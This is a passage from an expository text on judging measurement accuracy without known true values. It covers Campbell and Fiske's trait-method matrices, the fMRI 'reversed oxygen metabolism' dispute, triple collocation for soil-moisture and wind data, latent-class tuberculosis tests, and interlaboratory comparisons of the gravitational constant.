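| Anxiety, questionnaire | (0.80) | | | |
| Irritability, questionnaire | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Anxiety, friend | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Irritability, friend | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.80) |

The correlations of 0.50, between measures of the same trait by different methods, are the evidence of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske require them to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify further investigation. They should also be higher than the correlations between scores that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.15 here. Ideally, they are also higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, as they narrowly are here (0.50 against 0.45). With three or more traits, the psychologists could also check whether the correlations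 between traits follow the same pattern whichever method they use.

The traits account for only 0.15 (0.50 × 0.30) of the 0.45, and the shared method adds the other 0.30. A psychologist who had only the questionnaire would greatly overestimate how likely anxious people are to be irritable.

Suppose the friends rely partly on what people tell them about themselves, so that the two methods' biases correlate 0.5. Every correlation between a questionnaire score and a friend's rating rises by 0.15 (0.30 × 0.5). The convergent correlations rise to 0.65, although neither method has improved. The correlations between different traits also rise, from 0.15 to 0.30, so the gap is still 0.35. Campbell and Fiske therefore put more weight on the gap than on the size of the convergent correlation, and doubted that psychologists could usually hope for more than this relative evidence.

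### Matrices from real studies

Campbell and Fiske found few complete matrices in the literature, and most of those gave poor results. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty. That is nearly as high as the ratings' reliability of about 0.8. The courtesy ratings correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children had probably formed one general opinion of each classmate and applied it to every question.

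Animal experiments had the same problem. Anderson (1937) measured hunger and thirst by how much animals ran in an activity wheel, and the two measures correlated at 0.87. Hunger measured by the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured by an obstruction box, where an animal has to get past an obstacle. The wheel seems to have measured a tendency to run at least as much as it measured any particular drive.

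A test of "social intelligence" failed because its scores showed little sign of a social ability separate from what comprehension and vocabulary tests measure. Its three subtests correlated between 0.23 and 0.31 with each other, but the subtest on sense of humour correlated 0.48 with an ordinary comprehension test, and the one on recognising mental states correlated 0.47 with a vocabulary test.

Campbell and Fiske then rearranged these correlations, treating comprehension and vocabulary as the traits, and social and abstract content as two methods of measuring them. The correlations of 0.48 and 0.47, which had counted against social intelligence, now counted as evidence of modest convergent validity. Whether a source of variation is a trait or an unwanted effect of the method depends on what the tester wants to measure, so the matrix can't replace a definition of the measurand.

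Later researchers fitted statistical models that directly estimate how much the trait and the method each contribute to the scores. Marsh and colleagues (2026) write in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that these models often fail to converge on a solution, and that researchers don't agree on which version to use. Marsh and colleagues propose a new approach that applies Campbell and Fiske's guidelines to correlations from which a measurement model has removed random error.

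### Allowing for random error

Random error makes two measures agree less than the quantities behind them do. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, they add to the variation in each measure but not to the covariance between the measures. This gives the *attenuation* formula:

observed r = true r × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2).

Suppose two instruments have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. Even if they measure exactly the same thing, their expected correlation is only √(0.8 × 0.5), or 0.63. An observed correlation of 0.45 then corresponds to a true correlation of 0.45 / 0.63, or 0.71, so the evidence of convergence is much stronger than it first appears.

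The formula raises the correlation Kelley and Krey observed between their word-association test of courtesy and classmates' ratings from 0.13 to 0.27. The test had a reliability of 0.28, so the observed correlation could hardly have exceeded 0.48. The corrected correlation is still low, and random error can't be the main explanation.

But the formula corrects only for random error. In the invented matrix, the questionnaire and the friends' ratings measure exactly the same anxiety, so the corrected correlation should be 1. The formula gives 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.63, because a method's bias repeats from one measurement to the next and is included in the reliability as if it were real variation. For anxiety and irritability on the questionnaire, the correction raises the correlation from 0.45 to 0.56, further from the true value of 0.30.

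### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods is evidence that both are right if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each of two methods falsely detects something in 10% of the samples that don't contain it. If the mistakes are independent, both methods falsely detect it in only 1% of those samples, so a joint detection is much more convincing than a single one. If one fault causes all the mistakes, both methods falsely detect it in the same 10% of samples, and a joint detection is no more convincing than a single one.

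Partial independence helps less than one might expect. Suppose two methods are each wrong 10% of the time, and a common fault causes half of each method's mistakes while the rest are independent. Both methods will be wrong together about 5.3% of the time, with almost all of that coming from the common fault. Adding a third method with the same fault cannot bring the rate at which all of them are wrong below 5%. Many of the false bundles in the tractography competition appeared in most submissions because the methods shared a fault.

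It helps to list what could make each method wrong before comparing the results. A questionnaire and an interview look different, but someone who wants to hide a drinking problem can do so in both. A blood test would be wrong for different reasons.

Disagreement between instruments is evidence of a problem if it is larger than random error can explain. If two instruments have standard uncertainties of 1.5 and 2.0 units and their errors are independent, the difference between their readings has a standard uncertainty of √(1.5² + 2.0²), or 2.5. A difference of 2 units is unremarkable, but a difference of 8 means that at least one instrument has an unaccounted-for error or that the two measure different things. The size of the difference doesn't show which instrument is wrong. Estimating each one's error from such comparisons requires a third instrument and further assumptions.

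### Blood oxygen and oxygen use

Neuroscientists are now arguing about a disagreement of this kind. Functional MRI records the *BOLD* (blood-oxygenation-level-dependent) *signal*, which falls when the blood in a voxel contains more deoxygenated haemoglobin. Active brain tissue uses more oxygen, which by itself would lower the signal. But the percentage increase in blood flow is usually two to four times the percentage increase in oxygen use, so oxygen supply increases more than use and the signal rises. Researchers therefore usually interpret a higher signal as more activity and a lower one as less.

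This inference fails if blood flow doesn't rise enough. A standard formula, the Davis model, gives

BOLD change = M × [1 − F^(α−β) × O^β],

where F is blood flow and O is oxygen use, each divided by its resting value. With typical values (M = 5.5%, α = 0.23, β = 1.3), suppose oxygen use rises by 3.1%. If flow rises by 6.5%, the BOLD signal rises by 0.15%. If flow rises by only 1%, the signal falls by 0.16%, although the tissue is using just as much extra oxygen.

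Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, set out to discover how often this happens. They scanned 40 people who did mental arithmetic and, for comparison, an easy task in which they judged whether the first letter in a row was a vowel. Besides the BOLD signal, they estimated oxygen use from other MRI measurements:

oxygen use = blood flow × share of its oxygen that the tissue extracts × oxygen content of arterial blood.

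Epp and colleagues then took the median across people for each voxel and compared the direction of change in the BOLD signal with that in estimated oxygen use. Estimated oxygen use fell in 31% of the voxels where the BOLD signal rose, and rose in 66% of those where the signal fell. The figures were 12% and 54% for a task in which people recalled events from their own lives. The researchers concluded that about 40% of responding voxels had "reversed oxygen metabolism", and that such voxels meet a higher demand mainly by extracting more oxygen from the blood they already receive.

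TUM's press release, *40 percent of MRI signals do not correspond to actual brain activity* (2025), went further, saying that an increased signal goes with reduced brain activity in around 40% of cases. That figure covers both increases and decreases in signal; for increases alone, it was 31% in the main comparison. Epp also said in the release that the results could reverse the interpretation of many of the "tens of thousands" of fMRI studies. Petrova (2026) wrote on the news site PsyPost, in *Standard brain scans might misread oxygen metabolism in large portions of the cortex*, that scans could give backward readings in nearly half of responding regions.

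### How noise reverses a sign

A comparison of signs ignores how far each estimate is from zero. Suppose an estimate equals the true effect plus normally distributed noise. The probability that it has the wrong sign is

P(wrong sign) = Φ(−effect / standard deviation of the noise),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For an effect a quarter the size of its noise, this is Φ(−0.25), or 40%. It falls to 16% when the effect equals the noise and to 2% when the effect is twice as large. The relevant noise is that in the group figure, which is smaller than the noise in one person's scan. Averaging over 40 people reduces random noise by a factor of √40, or 6.3, so an effect a quarter the size of the noise in the average is only about a twenty-fifth of the noise in one person.

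The neuroscientist Alexander Huth simulated the comparison in 2026, using effect sizes from the study and what he considered moderate noise. In the simulation, the BOLD signal and oxygen use always changed in the same direction, but the noisy estimates had opposite signs in about 40% of voxels. So noise could have produced Epp's figure, but whether it did depends on how noisy the real estimates were.

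The data were public, so others could check. Goltermann and colleagues (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the arithmetic task for the 38 people with complete data. When they compared only the signs of the group averages, about 35% of voxels disagreed, close to the original result. They then classified a voxel only if its change in oxygen use differed significantly from zero, after correcting for the number of voxels:

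| BOLD response | Oxygen use changed in the same direction | Oxygen use changed in the opposite direction | No significant change in oxygen use |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responding voxels | 17.4% | 5.4% | 77.2% |
| Signal rose | 26.0% | 0.4% | 73.6% |
| Signal fell | 1.7% | 14.6% | 83.7% |

Almost every classifiable voxel fit the usual interpretation where the signal rose, but about nine in ten classifiable voxels contradicted it where the signal fell. A stricter test, which required the signs to match or differ consistently from person to person, classified only 75 of 19,190 voxels.

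The BOLD signal and oxygen use may still disagree in the 77.2% of voxels that are unclassified. According to one public review of the reanalysis, oxygen use in these voxels may have changed too little to detect or not at all, and a BOLD response without any change in oxygen use would itself be interesting. The reanalysis therefore removes most of the evidence for the 40% figure but doesn't establish the correct one.

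Random noise probably isn't the whole explanation either. In the typical responding voxel, the standard deviation of the oxygen change across people was 3.72 times the average change. With 38 people, the average was therefore about √38 / 3.72, or 1.7, standard errors from zero. Noise alone would typically put it about 0.7 standard errors away. This comparison is rough because neighbouring voxels share some of their errors, but it suggests that the estimates also contain either real changes in oxygen use or a systematic error.

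### Two measurements that share an input

One possible source of systematic error is that the methods overlap. To reduce noise in the voxel comparison, Epp and colleagues did not use a separate measurement of oxygen extraction during the task. They calculated it from the resting value and the BOLD change. With their scanner settings and average resting values, and leaving aside changes in blood volume, the formula is roughly

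change in extraction = −BOLD change / 0.16.

A BOLD increase of 0.37% therefore lowers the estimated extraction by 2.3%, so estimated oxygen use rises only if measured blood flow rises by more than about 2.4%. If the scanner records a flow increase of 6.5%, estimated oxygen use rises by 4%. If it misses most of that increase and records 1%, estimated oxygen use falls by 1.3%, and the voxel counts as reversed. Noise in the BOLD signal also pushes the BOLD result and the oxygen estimate in opposite directions. This shared error makes the two methods disagree, unlike the shared bias that produced agreement in the questionnaire example.

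Epp and colleagues anticipated some of these objections in the original paper. They repeated the experiment on ten people with matching voxel sizes and again found 40% of voxels reversed. When they kept only voxels with significant changes in flow or oxygen use and excluded those with large blood vessels, 11–29% of the positive responses and 68–78% of the negative ones were reversed. They also found voxels that behaved as expected when the memory task raised the signal but not when arithmetic lowered it, which makes a permanent fault in those voxels unlikely. The replication reduces the concern about mismatched voxels, but not about a bias built into the procedure.

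They also argued that a systematic bias would not affect the change between two tasks. This is true of the percentage change if the bias multiplies both values by the same factor, but not if the bias varies with the task. Another reviewer of the reanalysis suspected that voxels with a lot of arterial blood could give misleading estimates, because the injected contrast agent measured all the blood, while the BOLD signal depends mainly on veins and capillaries.

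The evidence about negative responses is stronger because some of it doesn't depend on the shared input. A separate analysis measured extraction during each task and averaged over whole regions. Oxygen use didn't fall significantly in any of the nine regions with a lower BOLD signal. It rose significantly in two of them, although Epp and colleagues hadn't corrected that result for the number of regions. Goltermann and colleagues note that their result for negative responses fits earlier studies that combined fMRI with positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks radioactive substances in the body. At least one of those studies measured the brain's use of glucose, so its errors had largely different sources.

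The two analyses leave much less reason to doubt the usual interpretation of rises in the BOLD signal. A direct test would compare the signal with PET scans that use radioactive oxygen, which Epp and colleagues call the gold standard. They chose MRI because these PET scans require an on-site cyclotron, expose healthy volunteers to radiation and involve taking blood from an artery.

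## Estimating each instrument's error from three that disagree

With three instruments instead of two, researchers can estimate the random error of each without knowing the true values, as long as their errors are unrelated. Remote-sensing scientists call this *triple collocation*, because it requires three measurements of the same place at the same time. Miralles and colleagues used it to estimate how poorly a single soil probe represents the area covered by a satellite measurement.

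The idea is simplest when all three instruments use the same scale, so that each reading is the true value plus an error. Subtracting instrument 2's reading from instrument 1's cancels the true value and leaves e₁ − e₂. Subtracting instrument 3's leaves e₁ − e₃. The two differences have only e₁ in common, so if we multiply them and average over many occasions, everything except the variance of e₁ averages to zero. Dorigo, Scipal and colleagues (2010), in *Error characterisation of global active and passive microwave soil moisture datasets*, use this form:

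error variance 1 = average of (x₁ − x₂)(x₁ − x₃).

Real instruments often have different scales. Suppose instrument i gives the reading

xᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢT + eᵢ,

where T is the true value, aᵢ a constant offset, bᵢ the change in the reading when T rises by one unit, and eᵢ a random error. Let V be the variance of T, Q₁₁ the variance of instrument 1's readings, and Q₁₂ the covariance between the readings of instruments 1 and 2, which is large when they rise and fall together. If the errors are independent of T and of each other, then

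Q₁₁ = b₁²V + error variance 1,

Q₁₂ = b₁b₂V, Q₁₃ = b₁b₃V, Q₂₃ = b₂b₃V.

Multiplying Q₁₂ by Q₁₃ and dividing by Q₂₃ gives b₁²V, the part of instrument 1's variance that comes from the truth. The rest is error:

error variance 1 = Q₁₁ − Q₁₂Q₁₃/Q₂₃.

Swapping the indices gives the estimates for the other two instruments. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen, 2012) lists further assumptions, including that each instrument's random error stays the same size across the whole range. It adds that collecting enough simultaneous measurements typically takes a year.

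### Why two instruments are too few

Two instruments give three numbers (Q₁₁, Q₂₂ and Q₁₂). Even if we use instrument 1's scale as the unit (b₁ = 1), there are four unknowns: V, b₂ and the two error variances. Suppose Q₁₁ is 5, Q₂₂ is 6 and Q₁₂ is 4. If the instruments respond equally to the truth, their error variances are 1 and 2, and instrument 1 is better. But if instrument 2 responds by 1.25 units for every unit of instrument 1, V is 3.2 and the error variances are 1.8 and 1, so instrument 2 is better. Both solutions fit the data exactly. With a third instrument, there are six numbers and six unknowns.

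Researchers often treat one instrument as the truth, which can make a well-calibrated second instrument look biased. Ad Stoffelen, the Dutch meteorologist who introduced triple collocation, explains why in *Scatterometry* (1998). Suppose the true wind along some direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 m/s, and the reference instrument has a random error of 2 m/s. When the reference reads 10 m/s, the true wind averages 10 × 25/(25 + 4), or 8.6 m/s, because some high readings are high by accident. A perfectly calibrated second instrument would seem to read 14% too low.

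### Winds at sea

Stoffelen applied the method to winds over the ocean in March 1995. He compared anemometers on buoys, a weather forecast model, and a satellite radar called a scatterometer, which infers the wind from the roughness of the sea surface. The 40,091 triplets came from only 1,465 separate buoy measurements. For the wind along the satellite's track, the estimated errors were 2.02 m/s for the buoys, 1.89 for the satellite and 1.11 for the model.

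The buoys, which other researchers had often treated as the truth, were the least accurate of the three. The errors are relative to the average wind over the fairly large areas that the model resolves, while a buoy measures the wind at one spot, so the anemometers weren't necessarily bad. Stoffelen attributed about 2.1 m²/s² of the buoys' error variance to this mismatch, called representativeness error. Subtracting it reduces the buoys' error from 2.02 m/s to √(2.02² − 2.1), or 1.41 m/s, when they are used to measure the wind at their own locations.

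The difference in scale also breaks the assumption of unrelated errors. The buoys and the satellite both detect small-scale variations in wind that the model smooths out, so they share an error relative to the model's coarser average. Stoffelen took an estimate of this shared variance, 0.75 m²/s², from earlier work and subtracted it from the covariance between buoys and satellite before applying the formula. Using 0.5 or 1.0 instead changed the model's calibration factor by only about 0.01, so the exact value mattered little here.

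### When instruments share an error

If three instruments respond equally to a truth with variance 4, and their errors are independent of the truth and of each other with variances 1, 2 and 4, their readings have variances of 5, 6 and 8, and every covariance is 4. Triple collocation then estimates the first instrument's error variance as 5 − 4 × 4/4 = 1, and likewise recovers the other two. The method's main weakness is errors that the instruments share and that have not been subtracted.

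Now suppose that the errors of instruments 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1. Q₁₂ rises to 5 and nothing else changes. The estimate for instrument 1 becomes 5 − 5 × 4/4, or 0, and the one for instrument 3 becomes 8 − 4 × 4/5, or 4.8. The last column of the table shows what happens if all three pairs of errors have a covariance of 1:

| Instrument | True error variance | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if 1 and 2 share an error | Estimate if all three share an error |
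|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 3 |

When only instruments 1 and 2 share an error, the formula counts that shared error as truth, so it underestimates their error variances and overestimates instrument 3's. This can reverse a ranking. If instruments 1 and 2 had error variances of 3 each and instrument 3 had 2.5, the same shared error would give estimates of 2, 2 and 3.3, and the best instrument would appear to be the worst. Comparing instruments 1 and 2 with each other is safer because, as long as they respond equally to the truth, both estimates fall by the same amount and the difference between them stays correct.

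The data usually don't reveal the shared covariance, because a model with six unknowns nearly always fits six numbers. In the example, the result is simply an estimate that instrument 3 responds by only 0.8 units to each unit of change. If the shared covariance were 1.2, the estimated error variance for instrument 1 would be −0.2. A variance can't be negative, so this should make a researcher suspicious, although a small sample can also produce a negative estimate.

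Replacing the third instrument doesn't help either. The estimate for instrument 1 is its true error variance minus the covariance between its errors and those of instrument 2 (adjusted for their scales), whichever independent instrument is third. A researcher who gets the same answer with several third instruments may therefore be repeating the same mistake.

*Evaluation of Assumptions in Soil Moisture Triple Collocation Analysis* (2014) tested triple collocation at four American watersheds with many ground instruments and found that, because of shared errors, it generally underestimated the random error of soil moisture products. The same risk arises when AI systems act as judges, because two measures from one pretrained model can have correlated errors (*When Predictions Become Regressors*, 2026).

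The simplest precaution is to leave out any data set that contains another. In *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026) used triple collocation to test whether a new way of tracking clouds in satellite images measures wind better than the existing method. They compared the two sets of satellite winds with weather balloon measurements. They did not use ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, because it already incorporates both the balloon measurements and the existing satellite winds. The new method was about 0.5 m/s more accurate in the images that show water vapour and less accurate in one infrared band. Both satellite methods assume that clouds and vapour drift with the wind, so they probably still share some error. That would make both look too accurate relative to the balloons, but should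 affect the comparison between them less.

### Three satellites and a fourth data set

In *Global-scale Evaluation of SMAP, SMOS and ASCAT Soil Moisture Products*, Chen, Crow and colleagues used triple collocation to compare three satellite instruments over most of the world's land. SMAP and the European SMOS measure natural microwave emission, whereas ASCAT sends out radar pulses and measures the echo. Because SMAP and SMOS work so similarly, the researchers never put them in the same triplet. They combined each with ASCAT and a computer model of the land surface from ECMWF, the European weather centre.

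Instead of error variances they calculated each product's correlation with the unknown truth:

R₁ = √(Q₁₂Q₁₃ / (Q₁₁Q₂₃)).

This is the square root of the share of instrument 1's variance that comes from variation in the true value. In the example above, it is √(4/5), or about 0.89. Unlike an error variance, it doesn't depend on which instrument's units the researcher adopts.

To look for shared errors, Chen and colleagues added a fourth data set from soil probes and other ground sensors at 271 sites. Four instruments give ten variances and covariances, but there are only eight unknowns if all errors are independent. This leaves enough information to estimate the covariance between one pair of instruments' errors.

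We can add a fourth instrument to the earlier example, with independent errors and a covariance of 4 with each of the others. Instruments 1, 3 and 4 form a triplet without the faulty pair, and the formula gives the correct error variance of 1 for instrument 1. If the errors of instruments 1 and 2 were independent, the covariance between the two instruments would be Q₁₃Q₂₄/Q₃₄, or 4. The observed value is 5, so their errors have a covariance of 1.

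This works only if the researcher already knows which pair might share an error. The same ten numbers fit equally well if instruments 1 and 2 have independent errors, while 3 and 4 share an error covariance of 0.8 and respond more weakly to the truth. Chen and colleagues assumed that ASCAT and the other satellite shared an error, because earlier studies had found one. The assumption seems reasonable, since a soil probe and a computer model have little in common.

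They did find shared errors. The median correlation between the errors was 0.19 for SMAP and ASCAT, and 0.15 for SMOS and ASCAT. As a result, triple collocation had overestimated every satellite's correlation with the truth at the ground sites:

| Product | Average correlation with the truth, worldwide | Share of locations where it ranked first | Overestimate at the ground sites |
|---|---|---|---|
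| SMAP | 0.76 | 52% | 0.06 |
| SMOS | 0.66 | 24% | 0.05 |
| ASCAT | 0.63 | 24% | 0.07 with SMAP, 0.12 with SMOS |

Subtracting the overestimates leaves the ranking unchanged and slightly widens ASCAT's gap to the other two. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the correlations. But at least 227 of the 271 sites are in the United States, so the check provides little evidence about whether the overestimates are similar in, say, central Africa.

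Random variation also matters, because each location had at most two years of data. Chen and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data in blocks of consecutive measurements, which preserves the tendency of wet days to follow wet days. SMAP was significantly better than SMOS at 47% of locations and significantly worse at 14%. At the other locations, the difference was not statistically significant.

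The worldwide averages leave out some of the hardest places to measure. The formula can't determine the sign of a correlation, so the researchers excluded every location where any two data sets were negatively correlated. This happens in deserts such as the Sahara, where earlier studies had found that radar and emission measurements sometimes move in opposite directions. At least one of the data sets must be poor there.

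### Errors that cancel out of the comparison

Like reliability, triple collocation is unaffected by a constant offset. If all three instruments read 0.05 m³/m³ too wet, it gives the same error estimates as if they were all correct. If their offsets differ, their averages show how far apart the instruments are, but not which is right.

The same is true of scale. Stoffelen assumed that the buoys were correct on average, and found that the satellite's winds were about 4% too weak and the model's about 6% too strong. If the buoys read too low, the satellite's winds were more than 4% too weak.

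Error variances depend on the chosen scale too. Dorigo and colleagues rescaled satellite readings to match the weather model ERA-Interim, then estimated average errors of 0.017 m³/m³ for ASCAT, 0.019 for another satellite sensor and 0.018 for the model itself. ERA-Interim is known to understate the difference between wet and dry soil, so the rescaling also shrank the satellites' errors. The estimates can therefore be used to rank the products, but even though all three are well below SMAP's requirement of 0.04, they can't be used to judge whether any product meets a requirement.

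Triple collocation also cannot detect an error that all the instruments share, as the last column of the earlier table shows. Regnault's air thermometers would have passed easily, regardless of the shape of the gas law. T in the formulas stands for whatever the instruments have in common, and the researcher has to argue that this is the measurand.

Finally, researchers often remove part of the signal before estimating errors. Chen and colleagues subtracted a 30-day moving average from each product so that the seasons, which all products follow to some extent, would not dominate the results. A satellite that puts the wet season a month late could therefore still do well in their comparison. In *Validation practices for satellite soil moisture retrievals*, Gruber, De Lannoy and colleagues recommend estimating offsets and scale errors separately from random error.

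### Tests that answer yes or no

Doctors have a similar problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease against a standard test that also makes mistakes. If they treat the standard test as perfect, they blame the new one for some of the standard test's errors. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of both. Statisticians call this approach *latent-class analysis* because each person's class (sick or healthy) is hidden.

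Two tests have four possible combined results, and the proportions must add up to one, so a single group of people supplies three independent numbers. There are five unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of people who have the disease. Hui and Walter used two groups in which the disease is not equally common. If the tests are equally accurate in both groups, the second group adds three numbers and one unknown, for a total of six numbers and six unknowns. Three tests on a single group also work, because they give seven numbers and seven unknowns.

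The equations resemble those of triple collocation. If a share θ of the group is sick, and test i has a false-positive rate αᵢ and a false-negative rate βᵢ, then the share who test positive on both is

θ(1 − β₁)(1 − β₂) + (1 − θ)α₁α₂,

provided the tests' errors are independent among the sick and among the healthy.

Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test:

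| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both negative | 528 | 367 |

The estimated false-positive rates were 0.7% for Mantoux and 1.6% for Tine, and the estimated false-negative rates were 3.4% and 3.1%. The estimated share of people with tuberculosis was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. Putting the school district's figures into the formula gives 2.5% positive on both tests, or 14 of the 555 people, which matches the observed number.

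Another solution fits the data just as well. It swaps the sick and the healthy, so that 97.3% of the school district has tuberculosis and both tests are nearly always wrong. Researchers have to rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than guessing.

Hui and Walter could partly check their estimates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been proved by growing the bacteria in a laboratory. Mantoux had missed 3.0% of these cases and Tine 3.3%, close to what they had estimated. The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study as the second group, and the check doesn't cover false positives.

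The two assumptions are harder to defend. Hui and Walter write that independence is reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example uses two skin tests that look for the same kind of swelling. Both could miss an infected person whose skin reacts weakly. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists equal accuracy in every group as a requirement of the method, which is also doubtful if sanatorium patients are sicker than infected people in a school district. By the model's estimate, only about 15 people in the school district had tuberculosis, so the data provide little evidence of how often the tests miss infected people there.

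Shared errors can mislead badly when a disease is rare. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 20 are sick. Three tests detect all of them, but the first two also react to a harmless infection that 20 healthy people have. The third test makes no mistakes. Because the first two tests always agree, latent-class analysis would count 40 people as sick and estimate that the third test misses half of them. As in triple collocation, the tests that share an error look too accurate, and the independent one looks worse than it is. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examined the effect of such dependent errors.

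### Comparing scans without the true value

Medical physicists use a related method called *regression without truth* to compare ways of measuring a quantity from a scan, such as how much of a radioactive drug a tumour has absorbed. As in triple collocation, they assume that each method's result is the true value times a slope, plus an offset and random noise. They also assume a general shape for the distribution of true values among patients, then find the parameters that make the observed results most likely. Liu and Jha (2026), in *Extending Regression Without Truth to Integrate Ground-Truth Measurements*, count about 13 parameters for three methods: three slopes, three offsets, three noise levels and four numbers that describe the distribution.

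Methods can be ranked by noise divided by slope. In one set of simulations, the first method had a slope of 0.97 and noise of 0.21, a ratio of 0.22. The second had a slope of 0.76 and noise of 0.13, a ratio of 0.17, and the third had a slope of 1.00 and noise of 0.09, a ratio of 0.09. Dividing by the slope prevents a method from looking precise merely because it shrinks all differences between patients, including the real ones.

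The assumed distribution supplies information that triple collocation doesn't have, and physicists have used it to deal with shared errors. *No-gold-standard evaluation of quantitative imaging methods in the presence of correlated noise* (2022) notes that methods measuring the same quantity in the same patient can easily have correlated noise, and estimates the correlations along with the other parameters. Its successor, *NGSE-Corr* (2026), ranked methods accurately in simulations with various amounts of correlated noise. But variances and covariances can't distinguish a shared error from real differences between patients, so the two have to be separated using the finer shape of the data, and the result is only as good as the assumption about that shape. *NGSE-Corr* also assumes that noise is the same for small and large values, which is untrue of many instruments.

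Estimating so many parameters normally requires many patients, and a trial of a new radioactive drug may have only a few. Liu and Jha therefore add measurements of phantoms and fit one set of slopes, offsets and noise levels to both kinds of data. In their simulations, ten phantom measurements and ten patients were enough to identify the most precise method almost every time. The task was fairly easy because the best method's ratio was about half the runner-up's and the simulated data met all the model's assumptions.

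The phantoms also fix the absolute scale and the offsets. Patient data can't do this, because doubling every true value and halving every slope would leave all the patients' results unchanged. But this works only if the phantoms are commutable, meaning that each method responds to them as it does to patients. If a method has a slope of 1.0 on a plastic sphere and 0.8 on a tumour, the phantom data will bias the estimate for patients.

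## Sending the same object to many laboratories

Systematic errors are often specific to a laboratory rather than to a type of instrument. The cause may be a faulty thermometer, a software mistake or the habits of the staff, and the laboratory can't find the error by repeating its own measurement. In a *round-robin test*, several laboratories measure the same object independently, and the spread of their results shows roughly how large such errors are.

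The organiser chooses an object that won't change in transit, and measures it before and after to make sure. If the object is a processed material, such as a reference serum, it should also be commutable with real samples. Every laboratory gets the same definition of the measurand, measures the object several times, and sends in a value with a stated uncertainty. The organiser keeps the results sealed until everyone has reported, because a laboratory that saw the other results might look for mistakes only when its own differed.

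National laboratories compare their kilograms this way. Since 2019 a fixed value of the Planck constant, rather than a metal cylinder, has defined the kilogram, so each institute has to produce the unit by experiment. Ten institutes took part in the third comparison, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, 2025). Six used Kibble balances, which weigh an object against an electromagnetic force. One used a similar device, and three used silicon spheres whose atoms they could in effect count.

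Suppose five laboratories each measure the thickness of a coating three times, and their averages are 9.8, 10.1, 10.2, 10.5 and 10.9 micrometres. Within each laboratory, single readings have a standard deviation of 0.1. This is the *repeatability*, the spread when nothing changes between measurements. The *reproducibility* is the spread when the laboratory changes as well:

reproducibility² = repeatability² + variance between laboratories.

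The five averages have a variance of 0.175. Imperfect repeatability accounts for 0.1²/3, or 0.003, of this, which leaves 0.172 between laboratories. The reproducibility is therefore √(0.01 + 0.172), or 0.43 micrometres, about four times the spread any one laboratory would estimate from its own readings.

The organiser then calculates a *consensus value*, usually an average that gives more weight to results with smaller stated uncertainties:

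consensus = Σ(xᵢ/uᵢ²) / Σ(1/uᵢ²),

where xᵢ is a laboratory's value and uᵢ its standard uncertainty. Each laboratory gets a score, (xᵢ − consensus)/uᵢ, which should lie between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time. If the consensus is 10.3, the laboratory that reported 10.9 scores 2 if it stated an uncertainty of 0.3, and 6 if it stated 0.1. The score tests a laboratory's claim about its own accuracy, so a laboratory can also improve it by claiming less.

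### Sixteen values for the strength of gravity

Newton's gravitational constant, G, sets how strongly any two masses attract each other. It is the same everywhere, so laboratories can compare their measurements of it without sending each other an object. They have to measure it on the ground, because a satellite's motion gives only the product of G and the Earth's mass. Two recent determinations of that product differ by less than two parts in 100 million, according to *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026), while the recommended value of G has an uncertainty of 22 parts per million, the largest of any constant on the official list.

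Most experiments to measure the gravitational constant, G, use a torsion balance. Small masses hang from a thin fibre, larger masses nearby attract them, and the experimenter calculates the force from how far the fibre twists. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019) collected 16 results in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value*, and the table shows seven of them. The scores are relative to the weighted average of all 16, which is 6.67429. All values of G are in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

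| Laboratory and year | G | Stated standard uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, Florence, 2014 | 6.67191 | 0.00099 | −2.4 |
| JILA, Boulder, 2010 | 6.67260 | 0.00025 | −6.8 |
| HUST, Wuhan, 2009 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 | −4.4 |
| HUST, Wuhan, 2018 (first method) | 6.674184 | 0.000078 | −1.3 |
| Zurich, 2006 | 6.67425 | 0.00012 | −0.3 |
| HUST, Wuhan, 2018 (second method) | 6.674484 | 0.000078 | +2.5 |
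| BIPM, Sèvres, 2014 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 | +7.8 |

The 16 values have a standard deviation of 0.00109, about four times the median stated uncertainty of 0.00026. Cochran's Q, a standard test, adds up the squared scores. If the stated uncertainties were right, Q would average 15 (one less than the number of results) and would exceed 25 only 5% of the time. Here Q is 198, and the BIPM and JILA results contribute more than half of that.

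The *Birge ratio* turns Q into a factor by which the laboratories have collectively understated their uncertainties:

Birge ratio = √(Q / (n − 1)) = √(198/15) = 3.6.

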